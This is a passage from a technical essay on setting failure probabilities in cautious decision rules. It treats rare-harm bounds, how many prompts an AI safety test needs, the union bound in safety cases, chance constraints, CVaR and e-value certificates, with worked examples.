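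They also prove that no method can keep the logarithmic dependence on δ for arbitrarily small δ. The smallest workable δ shrinks exponentially as the number of outcomes grows. With 20 outcomes, their guarantee for the median of means covers δ down to about 1 in 8,000, and with 100 it covers values far below any a team would want. So this limit matters mainly for very small datasets. Infinite variance is a more serious obstacle, because halving the margin can then take eight times as much data instead of four.

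Approximate bounds need particular care when δ is small. Devroye and colleagues cite results for outcomes with limited kurtosis (a measure of how much rare extremes contribute to the spread). The plain average of such outcomes behaves almost as if it were normally distributed when δ is well above 1/n, but it may not when δ is far below 1/n. With 2,000 outcomes, 1/n is 0.0005, so a t-test at a δ of one in a million would need some further justification, such as a narrow range of possible outcomes.

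This check fails if the candidate passes at the chosen δ only under a tail assumption that nobody can justify. A long record of mild outcomes does not justify one, because the extremes may be too rare to have appeared in it. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range, so if the range includes a catastrophe, the margin can be too large for the candidate to pass even at a moderate δ.

### Harms too rare to appear

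When the bound is about a harm rate, the usual evidence is a test in which nothing went wrong. Suppose a policy causes harm with probability p on each use, independently, and n test uses produce no harm. If p is greater than some rate u, the chance of such a clean result is

$$(1-p)^n\;<\;(1-u)^n\;\le\;e^{-un}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives the bound

$$u=\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

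At δ = 0.05 this is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If none of the 2,000 outcomes in the running example were harmful, the upper bound on the harm rate would be 0.15%, far below the 2.7% that Hoeffding's inequality gave. A single harmful outcome would raise the bound to about 4.7/n, or 0.24%.

Here, lowering δ takes much less extra testing than showing a lower harm rate. Lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million takes 4.6 times as many clean uses, while showing that the harm rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many. The company with the lifetime budget, which tolerated one minor harm in a million uses, would need three million clean test uses at δ = 0.05.

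Kaur calculates how many prompts a safety test of an AI model needs if the model gives no harmful answer. The first row below uses the exact form of the rule of three. The other rows compare an unsafe model with the stated harm rate to an acceptable model with half that rate.

| What a clean result shows | Harm rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unsafe model would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
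| The odds that the model is unsafe fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| The odds fall to a tenth | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| The odds fall to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

Kaur assumes that a laboratory's budget allows at most 100,000 prompts. With that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. A laboratory that can run ten million prompts could reach rates a hundred times lower, but for any budget there is some rate below which a clean result provides almost no evidence.

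Kaur compared these requirements with eight widely used test suites, which contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. At a harm rate of 1 in 100, seven of the eight are large enough to keep an unsafe model's chance of a clean result below 5%, but at 1 in 1,000 none are. A model with the lower rate would pass AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, 59% of the time and the largest suite 12% of the time. The audit uses only the size of each suite and assumes the harm rates. It may also overstate what the suites can detect, because the largest one consists of multiple-choice questions about safety and is not designed to elicit harmful answers.

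A pessimistic rule often requires showing that a new model is better than the current one, which is harder than bounding one model's harm rate. Kaur finds that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that the new model has halved a harm rate of 1 in 100, which is far more than any of the eight suites contains.

Similar prompts also provide less evidence than independent ones. If AdvBench's prompts came in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 between the results within each family, the 520 prompts would provide about as much evidence as 274 independent prompts, fewer than the 299 needed at a harm rate of 1 in 100.

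This check fails if ln(1/δ)/n is above the harm rate the team can tolerate. A system with an unacceptable harm rate could then produce the same clean result with probability greater than δ.

### Assumptions that may be wrong

Even a large, clean test puts an upper bound on the harm rate only for prompts like those it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found the test prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison covers ordinary users, not attackers, whose requests might be closer to the test prompts. But if a test omits some kind of query, a model could give a harmful answer to every such query and still get a perfect result.

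Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a way to account for such mistakes. Let X be the event that a catastrophe happens and A the event that the argument about its probability is sound. Then

$$P(X)=P(X\mid A)\,P(A)+P(X\mid \text{not }A)\,P(\text{not }A).$$

A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion gives only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the report is flawed.

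The same formula applies to a candidate worse than the baseline. If the analysis is sound, the candidate passes with probability at most δ. Suppose the analysis has a 1% chance of being seriously flawed, and that in that case the candidate would pass half the time.

| δ | Highest overall chance that the bad candidate passes | Outcomes needed with a lead of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5.45% | 940 |
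| 0.01 | 1.49% | 1,440 |
| 0.001 | 0.60% | 2,160 |
| 0.000001 | 0.50% | 4,320 |

Lowering δ from 0.001 to one in a million doubles the data needed but reduces the overall chance of failure by only a tenth of a percentage point. Readers who see that the team used a δ of one in a million will probably think the decision is thousands of times safer than it is.

Nobody knows the chance of a flaw, but Ord and colleagues collect some evidence that it is not tiny. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so the share with serious flaws is probably higher. About 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, although most came from rounding or copying. Work on pessimistic rules has also contained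 errors, such as the mistaken limit for repeated use in Thomas and colleagues' 2015 paper.

Ord and colleagues suggest separately estimating the chances that the theory is adequate, that the model fits the case, and that the calculation is correct, then multiplying them. For a lower confidence bound, the theory might be the inequality, the model the claim that outcomes are independent and resemble future ones, and the calculation the code. If these have a 99.9%, 97% and 99% chance of being right, the analysis has about a 4% chance of being flawed. Most of that risk comes from the model, so examining how the team collected its data would be more useful than checking the inequality again.

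Ord and colleagues argue that when the stated probability is extremely low, almost any flaw that matters will make the true risk higher than the stated one, because there is hardly any room for it to be lower. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports an extreme case, in which a physicist discussing the dangers of collider experiments spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough for us to treat such a figure as the actual risk.

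### Doubt about a reliability claim

Engineers who assess safety-critical software have the same problem. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, consider an expert who is sure to degree 1 − x that a system fails on at most a fraction y of the occasions when it is needed. In the worst case consistent with this belief, the system fails at exactly the rate y if the expert is right and fails every time if not. The probability of failure on the next occasion is then

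$$(1-x)\,y+x\;=\;x+y-xy.$$

If the expert is 99% sure that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000, the worst-case probability of failure is 1.01%, about a hundred times the claimed rate. To guarantee a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 with the same claim, the expert would have to be 99.91% sure. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would express the confidence needed for much stricter requirements, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

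The formula is deliberately pessimistic, since few systems that experts have examined fail every time. In *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) show that a little testing removes much of this pessimism. If an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 2,000 occasions, the worst-case probability of failure starts at about 1.05%. After 50 tests without a failure, this probability drops to 0.057%, because a system that nearly always fails would almost certainly have failed at least one of them. Further tests cannot bring it below 1 in 2,000 (0.05%) unless the expert believed beforehand that the system might have a lower failure rate, or no faults at all.

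This calculation assumes that the tests represent real use and that whoever judges the results never misses a failure. Testing reduces doubt about the system but does not check these assumptions. The records can also lack necessary detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a planned maneuver or intervenes. If the log counts the monitor's failures without separating missed dangers from needless interventions, the assessor has to guess how many there were of each. Salako and Muhammad show that even when assessors try to use such data cautiously, their conclusions can be dangerously optimistic.

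Doubts also add up when a claim rests on several others. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) sums the doubts about every supporting claim in a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. This is the union bound again. If an argument needs ten claims and each is 99% certain, the bound guarantees only 90% certainty in the conclusion. Guaranteeing 95% would require each claim to be 99.5% certain, and a full safety case has many more than ten claims. The paper concludes that even 95% is hard to reach in practice and may easily be too low for a high-risk system.

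The assumptions cannot support δ if δ is far below a reasonable estimate of the chance that the analysis is wrong. A rough estimate is enough. For example, if a team thinks the chance of an error in its data pipeline is above about 1%, it gains nothing by setting δ to one in a million.

### A strict target and a loose one

*ThinkJev* (Ding, Yang and Liu, 2026) shows what can happen at either extreme. It studies multiple-choice decisions that a language model can answer either immediately or after writing out its reasoning. Immediate answers take a fraction of a second but are more often wrong. The system accepts an immediate answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold, and otherwise lets the model reason first.

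Ding and colleagues chose the threshold on labeled data with a method called Learn-then-Test. The user sets a target error rate for the accepted answers, and the method keeps the true error rate at or below the target with probability at least 1 − δ. They fixed δ at 0.05 and tried targets of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10% on four models from the Qwen family.

At the 1% target, three of the four models had no immediate answers accepted, so the guarantee held trivially for them. By the zero-failure bound, a 1% target needs about 300 independent examples without an error, and these models made mistakes even among their most confident answers. A smaller δ would have made acceptance even harder, since δ = 0.001 requires almost 700 examples without an error.

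At the 10% target, the fourth model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered 37.6% of the 8,359 test decisions immediately and got 10.5% of those wrong. Ding and colleagues count this as a violation of the criterion they set in advance, but it does not prove that the guarantee failed. The 95% interval for the error rate runs from 9.5% to 11.7%, so the true rate may be within the target. Also, each of the 16 combinations of model and target is allowed to fail with probability 0.05, so the expected number of failures can be as high as 0.8.

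The other possibility is that the test decisions differed in some relevant way from the data used to choose the threshold. The guarantee assumes that both come from the same distribution, and Ding and colleagues warn that thresholds may not carry over to a new domain. A single result slightly above the target isn't enough to tell whether the cause was bad luck or a wrong assumption. A company that saw such a result after deployment would need to collect new labeled data to find out.

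### When the evidence falls short

If the data cannot support the chosen δ, the team can look for a different kind of evidence. Kaur shows that tests which separate safe from unsafe models well provide much stronger evidence than additional routine prompts. Suppose skilled attackers can get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. If they find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall to a ninth of their previous value. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction takes about 4,400 routine prompts with no harmful output. The attackers' success rates have to come from trials on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never report them. A hundred attempts that build on one another count as only one trial.

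If an argument rests on doubtful assumptions, a second argument can help, but it helps much less if it shares the first one's flaws. For example, a fault in the records would undermine every analysis that uses them.

The team can also narrow the claim. A clean result on AdvBench supports the claim that the harm rate is at most 1 in 174 at δ = 0.05, and Kaur recommends that laboratories state this figure instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful output. The company must then use the system only where a harm rate of 1 in 174 is acceptable, for example where a person checks each answer.

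Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor shows how this can work. Bishop and colleagues report that the software that shuts down the reactor was supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 occasions, but experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a stronger claim could be made for a simpler backup system. The regulators accepted the weaker claim for the software without lowering the standard for the plant, because the backup made up the difference. Later tests of the software supported the weaker claim with high confidence.

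If neither approach works, the rule should keep the baseline. In Ding and colleagues' experiment, this meant letting the model reason before every answer, which took a median of 30 seconds on the smallest model. The baseline may still miss the target. At the 1% target, the rule accepted no immediate answers from three of the models, and those models got between 17% and 23% of all decisions wrong even with reasoning. A team whose baseline is this far from its target may also need to restrict what the baseline does.

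If a candidate fails, the team should not raise δ to make it pass. The team chose δ based on how much harm a mistake would do, and a shortage of data does not reduce that harm. Switching to a less demanding bound after a candidate has failed, for example from Hoeffding's bound to the t-test, has the same effect as raising δ. If the team has good reasons to revise δ or the bound, it can write down the new choice and apply it to new data.

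## Whether any delta can express aversion to catastrophe

The earlier formula for δ based on a tolerated increase t in expected loss assumed that no loss exceeds 1. If a wrong selection could instead cost up to M more than keeping the baseline, failures add at most δM to the expected loss, and the formula becomes

$$\delta=\frac{t}{M},$$

which makes δ ten times smaller when the possible catastrophe is ten times worse.

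By this reasoning, caution about catastrophe takes relatively little extra data. In the running example, suppose a regulator will fine the company the equivalent of 10,000 successes if its new policy is worse than the old one. If the company tolerates an expected increase of 0.01, δ must be one in a million. A policy with a lead of 0.04 then needs 4,320 outcomes to pass, three times as many as at δ = 0.01. If the fine were a thousand times larger, the policy would need 6,480.

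Here δ expresses aversion to catastrophe, because the fine depends only on whether the selection was wrong. But most catastrophes are single very bad outcomes that happen while a policy is running. A rule can either limit the probability of such outcomes or include them in the score it bounds.

### Limiting the probability of a catastrophe

Suppose a baseline never causes an accident, but its slowness always causes a loss of 1 unit. Two faster options, Mild and Severe, each cause an accident with probability 0.0009. The loss from an accident is 1 unit with Mild and 1,000,000 units with Severe. If the team requires an accident probability of at most 0.001, both options pass, although their expected losses are 0.0009 and 900 units. Lowering the limit does not help, because any limit that rejects Severe also rejects Mild.

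Operations researchers call such limits chance constraints. *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) explains that they are equivalent to limits on the "value at risk", a quantile of the loss. At the 0.001 level, the value at risk is the smallest amount that losses exceed with probability at most 0.001. It is zero for both options here, because each loses nothing in more than 99.9% of cases. Losses in the remaining cases can grow without changing the value at risk.

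### Including the catastrophe in the score

Suppose instead that the new policy in the running example might, very rarely, cause a loss of 10,000 on a single use, so that outcomes lie between −10,000 and 1. With 2,000 outcomes and δ = 0.01, the wider range raises Hoeffding's margin from 0.034 to about 339. A policy with a lead of 0.04 would need about 144 billion outcomes instead of 1,440 to pass.

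The team would need far fewer outcomes if it scored an accident as 0 in the main test and bounded the accident rate separately. If each bound has a δ of 0.005 and no accidents occur, about 1.4 million outcomes are enough, which is still almost 700 times as many as the team has.

With 2,000 outcomes, no rule can reliably adopt a harmless policy while keeping the probability of adopting a dangerous one to at most 0.01. For example, a harmless policy might have a mean of 0.64, and a dangerous one might score the same except for an accident once in 200,000 uses. If the accidents lower the dangerous policy's mean by 0.05, its true mean is 0.59, which is below the baseline. But 99% of its datasets contain no accident and cannot be told apart from the harmless policy's. A rule that adopts the dangerous policy with probability at most 0.01 can therefore adopt the harmless one with probability at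 most 0.01/0.99, or about 1%.

If the team left the accident out and kept treating outcomes as if they lay between 0 and 1, the stated δ would be false. For example, a policy might succeed on 70% of its uses but have an accident once in 50,000, which lowers its true mean to 0.50. At a stated δ of one in a million, the rule would adopt this policy about 96% of the time, because the policy almost always passes when the test contains no accident.

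### Losses without a maximum

If losses have no maximum, no positive δ is small enough to keep δM tolerable for every possible loss M. Even when δ is one in a billion, a possible loss of a trillion can add as much as 1,000 to the expected loss.

Setting δ to zero removes the problem, but it also makes the data useless. Manganelli's investor then never leaves her original plan. Without a plan to fall back on, she would have to prepare for the worst possible case. Andrews and Chen prove a result that explains why. Any recommendation with a high-probability bound on its loss can be matched or improved by choosing the action with the smallest worst-case loss over some confidence set. Lowering δ enlarges this set, and when δ is zero, the set has to contain every possibility.

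Data can become useless even before δ reaches zero. Bennouna and Van Parys (2021), in *Learning and Decision-Making with Data*, study decisions based on n independent observations, each with finitely many possible values. They require the estimate of a decision's cost to be too low with probability at most about δ, which may shrink as n grows. They then find the estimate that meets this requirement while adding the least to the average observed cost. Which estimate this is depends on how fast ln(1/δ) grows with n.

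| Growth of ln(1/δ) | Best estimate of the cost | Does it approach the true cost? |
|---|---|---|
| Slower than n | The observed average plus a penalty based on the variance | Yes |
| In proportion to n | The worst average cost over all distributions within a fixed distance of the data | No |
| Faster than n | The cost of the worst possible outcome, whatever the data | No |

These results hold in the limit of large samples, but the earlier bound for harms that never appear in a test shows the reason at any sample size. In its exact form, it means that a rule with failure probability δ has to allow for an unseen outcome with any probability below

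$$1-\delta^{1/n}.$$

With 2,000 observations and δ = 0.001, the rule must allow for an unseen outcome with a probability of up to 0.35%. With δ = e⁻²⁰⁰⁰, this limit rises to 63%, and with δ = e⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ it exceeds 99.99%, so the observations rule out almost nothing.

With 2,000 observations, a team that sets δ to t/M would reach such values only if M had more than 800 digits. For ordinary catastrophes, as in the previous example, the difficulty is that 2,000 observations contain too little information about rare accidents. Bennouna and Van Parys's result matters more for people who regard some outcome, such as human extinction, as infinitely bad.

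### The attitude to risk behind a fixed delta

Comparing pessimistic rules with the usual economic model of risk aversion shows another limitation. Suppose that, given the data, the team's beliefs about a policy's value follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. A pessimistic rule might score the policy at m − zσ, the level that its value has probability δ of falling below. The multiplier z depends only on δ and is about 2.33 when δ = 0.01.

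A person with exponential utility assigns a value x the utility −exp(−ρx), where a larger ρ means more aversion to risk. For normally distributed values,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\rho x}\right]=e^{-\rho m+\rho^2\sigma^2/2},$$

so this person is indifferent between the policy and a certain value of m − ρσ²/2. The two penalties are equal when zσ = ρσ²/2, which gives

$$\rho=\frac{2z}{\sigma}.$$

A fixed δ therefore implies lower risk aversion when uncertainty is greater. The table compares a δ of 0.01 with a constant ρ of 4.65, which gives the same penalty when σ is 1.

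| σ | Penalty at δ = 0.01 | Penalty at ρ = 4.65 | δ that would give the second penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.16 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.33 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 4.65 | 9.31 | 0.0000016 |

Someone with constant risk aversion would have to make δ about 6,000 times smaller when σ doubles from 1 to 2. A team that uses the same δ for a minor change and a far more uncertain one is implicitly less averse to risk in the second case, even though the penalty is larger.

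The comparison shows that a fixed δ, which Manganelli calls a coefficient of statistical risk aversion, is not a fixed level of risk aversion in the economist's sense. It does not prove that a fixed δ is irrational, because a rational person need not have exponential utility. Exponential utility can also be too cautious. If the probability of large losses falls more slowly than exponentially, the penalty is infinite, and a person with that utility would reject the policy however good it was otherwise.

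### Ignoring small probabilities

Some philosophers think people should ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. If they are right, it may not be a mistake for a rule to ignore a catastrophe with probability 0.0009.

The case for ignoring very small probabilities comes mostly from gambles with enormous prizes. In the Pascal's mugging thought experiment, a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic to repay you with 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. However little you believe him, he can name a prize so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

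The St. Petersburg game has a similar structure. A fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the player wins $2 if that takes one toss, $4 if it takes two, $8 if it takes three, and so on. Each possible length adds $1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. In 1714 Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating small enough probabilities as zero. If the player ignores every length with a probability below 0.001, only games of up to nine tosses count, and the game is worth about $9.

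A common alternative is to cap the value of a prize. Barrington cites an example by the philosopher Bradley Monton in which this does not help. Someone with 1,000 days left to live can stake 999 of them on a version of the game that pays in days and stops after 999 tosses. The expected prize equals the stake, but the player has a 7/8 chance of being left with less than ten days.

Using a lower bound avoids favoring such gambles, because increasing a very unlikely prize does not raise the bound. But a rule that limits only the probability of a bad outcome is also insensitive to the size of very unlikely losses, so Barrington's objections to ignoring small probabilities apply to it too. Someone who ignores an outcome cannot distinguish a small chance of it from a much smaller one, or a bad outcome from a far worse one, and has no reason to pay for protection against it. By the same reasoning,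 a team that has dismissed an accident as too improbable to matter would refuse even a very cheap device that prevents it.

Barrington also objects that the result depends on how people group outcomes, as with the two commanders, where one missile could hit either of two buildings. The St. Petersburg game has the same problem. If the player treats all games of ten tosses or more as a single possibility, its probability is 1 in 512, which is above the threshold of 0.001, so the player can no longer ignore it. The value of the game is then infinite again. Lowering the threshold only changes the point at which this happens.

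### When better information makes things worse

Limits on the probability of failure can also make it look better to know less. *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives a chance-constrained problem in which information has negative value, and perfect information is worse than partial information.

Suppose a clinic must have at least a 95% chance of stocking enough doses of an antidote, and each dose costs 1 unit. There is a 96% chance that it will need one dose and a 4% chance that it will need 100. Without further information, the clinic can satisfy the rule by stocking one dose.

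If a perfect forecast becomes available, the clinic must stock 100 doses whenever the forecast predicts a large emergency, because a single dose would certainly fall short. This raises its average cost to 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 100 = 4.96. A forecast that detects only half of the large emergencies and never gives a false alarm raises the average cost to 2.98. Based on cost alone, the clinic should refuse both forecasts, and the perfect one is worse.

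The costs leave out the patients who go without treatment. If each missing dose costs 50 units, the clinic should stock 100 doses when it has no forecast, at a cost of 100. A perfect forecast lowers the average cost to 4.96, so it is worth about 95 units. The forecast looked harmful only because the rule limited the probability of a shortage but not its size.

Researchers argued for years about whether Blau had found a defect in chance constraints. Charnes and Cooper, who had developed the method, disputed his reasoning in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*. In 1981 *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, by Hogan, Morris and Thompson, compared the method with models that put a price on each shortfall and called it "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper replied in 1983 that the article's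 own example contained an error. Jagannathan removed the anomaly by adding a utility function, but a 1987 response pointed out that this changes the problem and so does not refute Blau's example. Similarly, putting a price on the clinic's missing doses removes the anomaly but changes the clinic's aim.

Other cautious rules can have the same problem. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) studies people who judge each option by its lowest expected value over a set of probabilities. Free information can have negative value for them if they must act on it, but not if they may ignore it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (2026) finds more generally that better data can hurt when a rule does not choose the best action for every belief the data might produce.

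A team that fixes δ before seeing the data avoids the clinic's problem. This δ limits how often the rule fails over all possible datasets, and the team can decide in advance to ignore any extra measurements, so having access to them cannot make the best available rule worse. The clinic, by contrast, had to satisfy its limit again after each forecast, whatever the forecast was.

### Rules that take severity into account

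Several rules can distinguish Mild from Severe. We can compare these rules using another option, Remote, which also risks an accident costing 1,000,000, but with a probability of only 1 in 10 billion. As before, the baseline costs 1 unit for certain.

| Rule | Mild | Severe | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident probability at most 0.001 | passes | passes | passes |
| Probability of losing x or more at most 0.001/x | passes | fails | passes |
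| Average loss in the worst 0.1% of cases (baseline: 1) | 0.9 | 900,000 | 0.1 |
| Highest chance of adoption with an e-value certificate | no limit below 1 | 1 in 900 | no limit below 1 |
| Expected loss, including accidents (baseline: 1) | 0.0009 | 900 | 0.0001 |
| Worst possible loss (baseline: 1) | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

A limit that tightens with severity generalizes the aircraft rules, which set a lower maximum probability for each more serious class of failure. In the table, the probability of an accident that causes a loss of x or more must be at most 0.001/x, for every x from 1 upwards. Because each limit applies to the total probability of all such losses, dividing an accident into several less likely ones does not evade it. In Barrington's case, both commanders have a 0.4% chance of killing at least 99 people, however many buildings the missile could hit.

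If losses have no maximum, the limits must tighten faster than the losses grow. The expected loss is the area under the curve of these probabilities:

$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\int_0^\infty P(L\ge x)\,dx.$$

With a limit of 0.001/x, losses between 1 and M can contribute up to 0.001 × ln M to the expected loss, which grows without bound as M increases. With a limit of 0.001/x², they contribute at most 0.001 whatever M is, but Remote then fails. The main weakness of such limits is that tests can rarely show that a policy satisfies them. At x = 1,000,000, even the looser limit allows only one accident in a billion uses, and supporting that rate at δ = 0.05 would take about three billion uses without an accident.

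A team can also limit average losses separately for each type of harm. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) describes a framework in which each expected loss must stay within its own budget. The framework uses e-values, the measures of evidence that also allow a late choice of δ, to certify that the rule meets this condition. The team still has to choose the budgets, and a budget for average loss allows very large losses if they are rare enough.

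**Conditional value at risk (CVaR)** is the average loss in the worst share β of cases. It equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta=\min_c\left\{c+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(L-c,0)]}{\beta}\right\}.$$

For accidents rarer than β, the best c in the example is zero, and CVaR is the expected loss divided by β. It therefore rejects Severe, but it does not treat one enormous loss as worse than many smaller ones with the same total. A loss of 1,000,000 with probability one in a million and a loss of 1,000 with probability one in a thousand both have a CVaR of 1,000 at β = 0.001. For normally distributed losses, CVaR also implies the same attitude to risk as a fixed δ, because its penalty is proportional to σ. CVaR is also hard to estimate, because the worst 0.1% of 2,000 outcomes is only two.

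Two related limits also depend on the size of a violation. *Online Primal-Dual Algorithms For Stochastic Resource Allocation Problems* (2022) limits the average size of a violation when one occurs. On its own, this limit can favor a worse option. Adding a 9% chance of a separate accident with a loss of 1 unit to Severe would lower its average loss per accident from 1,000,000 to about 9,900. The paper avoids most of this problem by also limiting the probability of a violation. *On convex problems in chance-constrained stochastic model predictive control* (2009) describes a limit on the expected violation that counts cases without a violation as zero, so adding small accidents can only make an option look worse.

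The e-value certificates of Andrews and Chen do not require losses to have a maximum. Their certificate R is a number computed from the data such that, if L is the true loss of the recommended action,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{R}\right]\le 1.$$

The decision-maker adopts the action only if R is at most C, the baseline's loss. If she adopts it, she loses L, which is at most C × L/R. If she does not, she loses C. Her loss is therefore never more than C × (L/R + 1), and her expected loss is at most 2C.

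The condition also lowers the permitted failure probability as the loss grows. An action whose true loss is at least ℓ can be adopted with probability at most C/ℓ, since otherwise the average of L/R would exceed 1. Severe has an expected loss of 900, so the rule could adopt it at most once in 900 datasets.

To build a certificate, the analyst divides the action's loss in each possible state of the world by an e-value against that state, and takes the largest result. Suppose an accident costs 1,000,000 but nobody knows its probability p. After n test uses without an accident, an e-value against p is 1/(1 − p)ⁿ, and the certificate is the largest value of

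$$1{,}000{,}000\times p\,(1-p)^n,$$

which is about 1,000,000/(2.718n). After 2,000 clean uses the certificate is 184, far above the baseline's loss of 1. It falls to 1 after about 368,000 clean uses. An ordinary bound at δ = 0.05 would need about three million clean uses. The general formula C + δ(M − C) would then guarantee only an expected loss below about 50,000, because it does not use the fact that more dangerous policies pass less often.

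The drawback is weak protection against moderately bad options. If the test requires 368,000 clean uses, a policy with an expected loss of 2, twice the baseline's, would pass 48% of the time. A decision-maker can ask for a stricter certificate, with an average L/R of at most 0.1 instead of 1. This limits her expected loss to 1.1C, but the test needs ten times as many clean uses. The guarantee holds without a maximum loss, but the number of uses grows in proportion to the loss from an accident, so no amount of clean testing would produce a useful certificate here if that loss had no upper limit.

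Losses also have to be non-negative, and the guarantee depends on where zero is set. Adding 10 units of unavoidable loss to every option raises C from 1 to 11 and the permitted expected loss from 2 to 22. When Andrews and Chen applied their method to choosing a language model from a public leaderboard, scores had no upper limit, so they measured loss as the shortfall from the best model.

The most direct way to express aversion to catastrophe is to assign it an explicit loss, K. If an accident has probability p, the team subtracts Kp from the option's benefits. Van Dantzig treated floods this way, and it makes the trade-off visible and open to challenge. But someone has to defend the choice of K, and p remains uncertain. With no accidents in 2,000 uses, the upper bound on p at δ = 0.05 is 0.0015, so if K is 1,000,000, the expected loss could be as high as 1,500 per use. If K has no limit,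 Pascal's mugger can also exploit the team by threatening a loss large enough to outweigh any doubt about his honesty. Capping K prevents this, but then all losses above the cap count equally.

Finally, a worst-case rule picks the option whose largest possible loss is smallest, which requires no probabilities. In the example, this rules out Severe, but it also rules out Remote, even though Remote's expected loss is a ten-thousandth of the baseline's. It also ranks Mild and the baseline equally, although Mild loses 1 unit in fewer than one in a thousand uses and the baseline loses 1 unit every time. If every option, including the baseline, could end in the same catastrophe, the rule gives no guidance.
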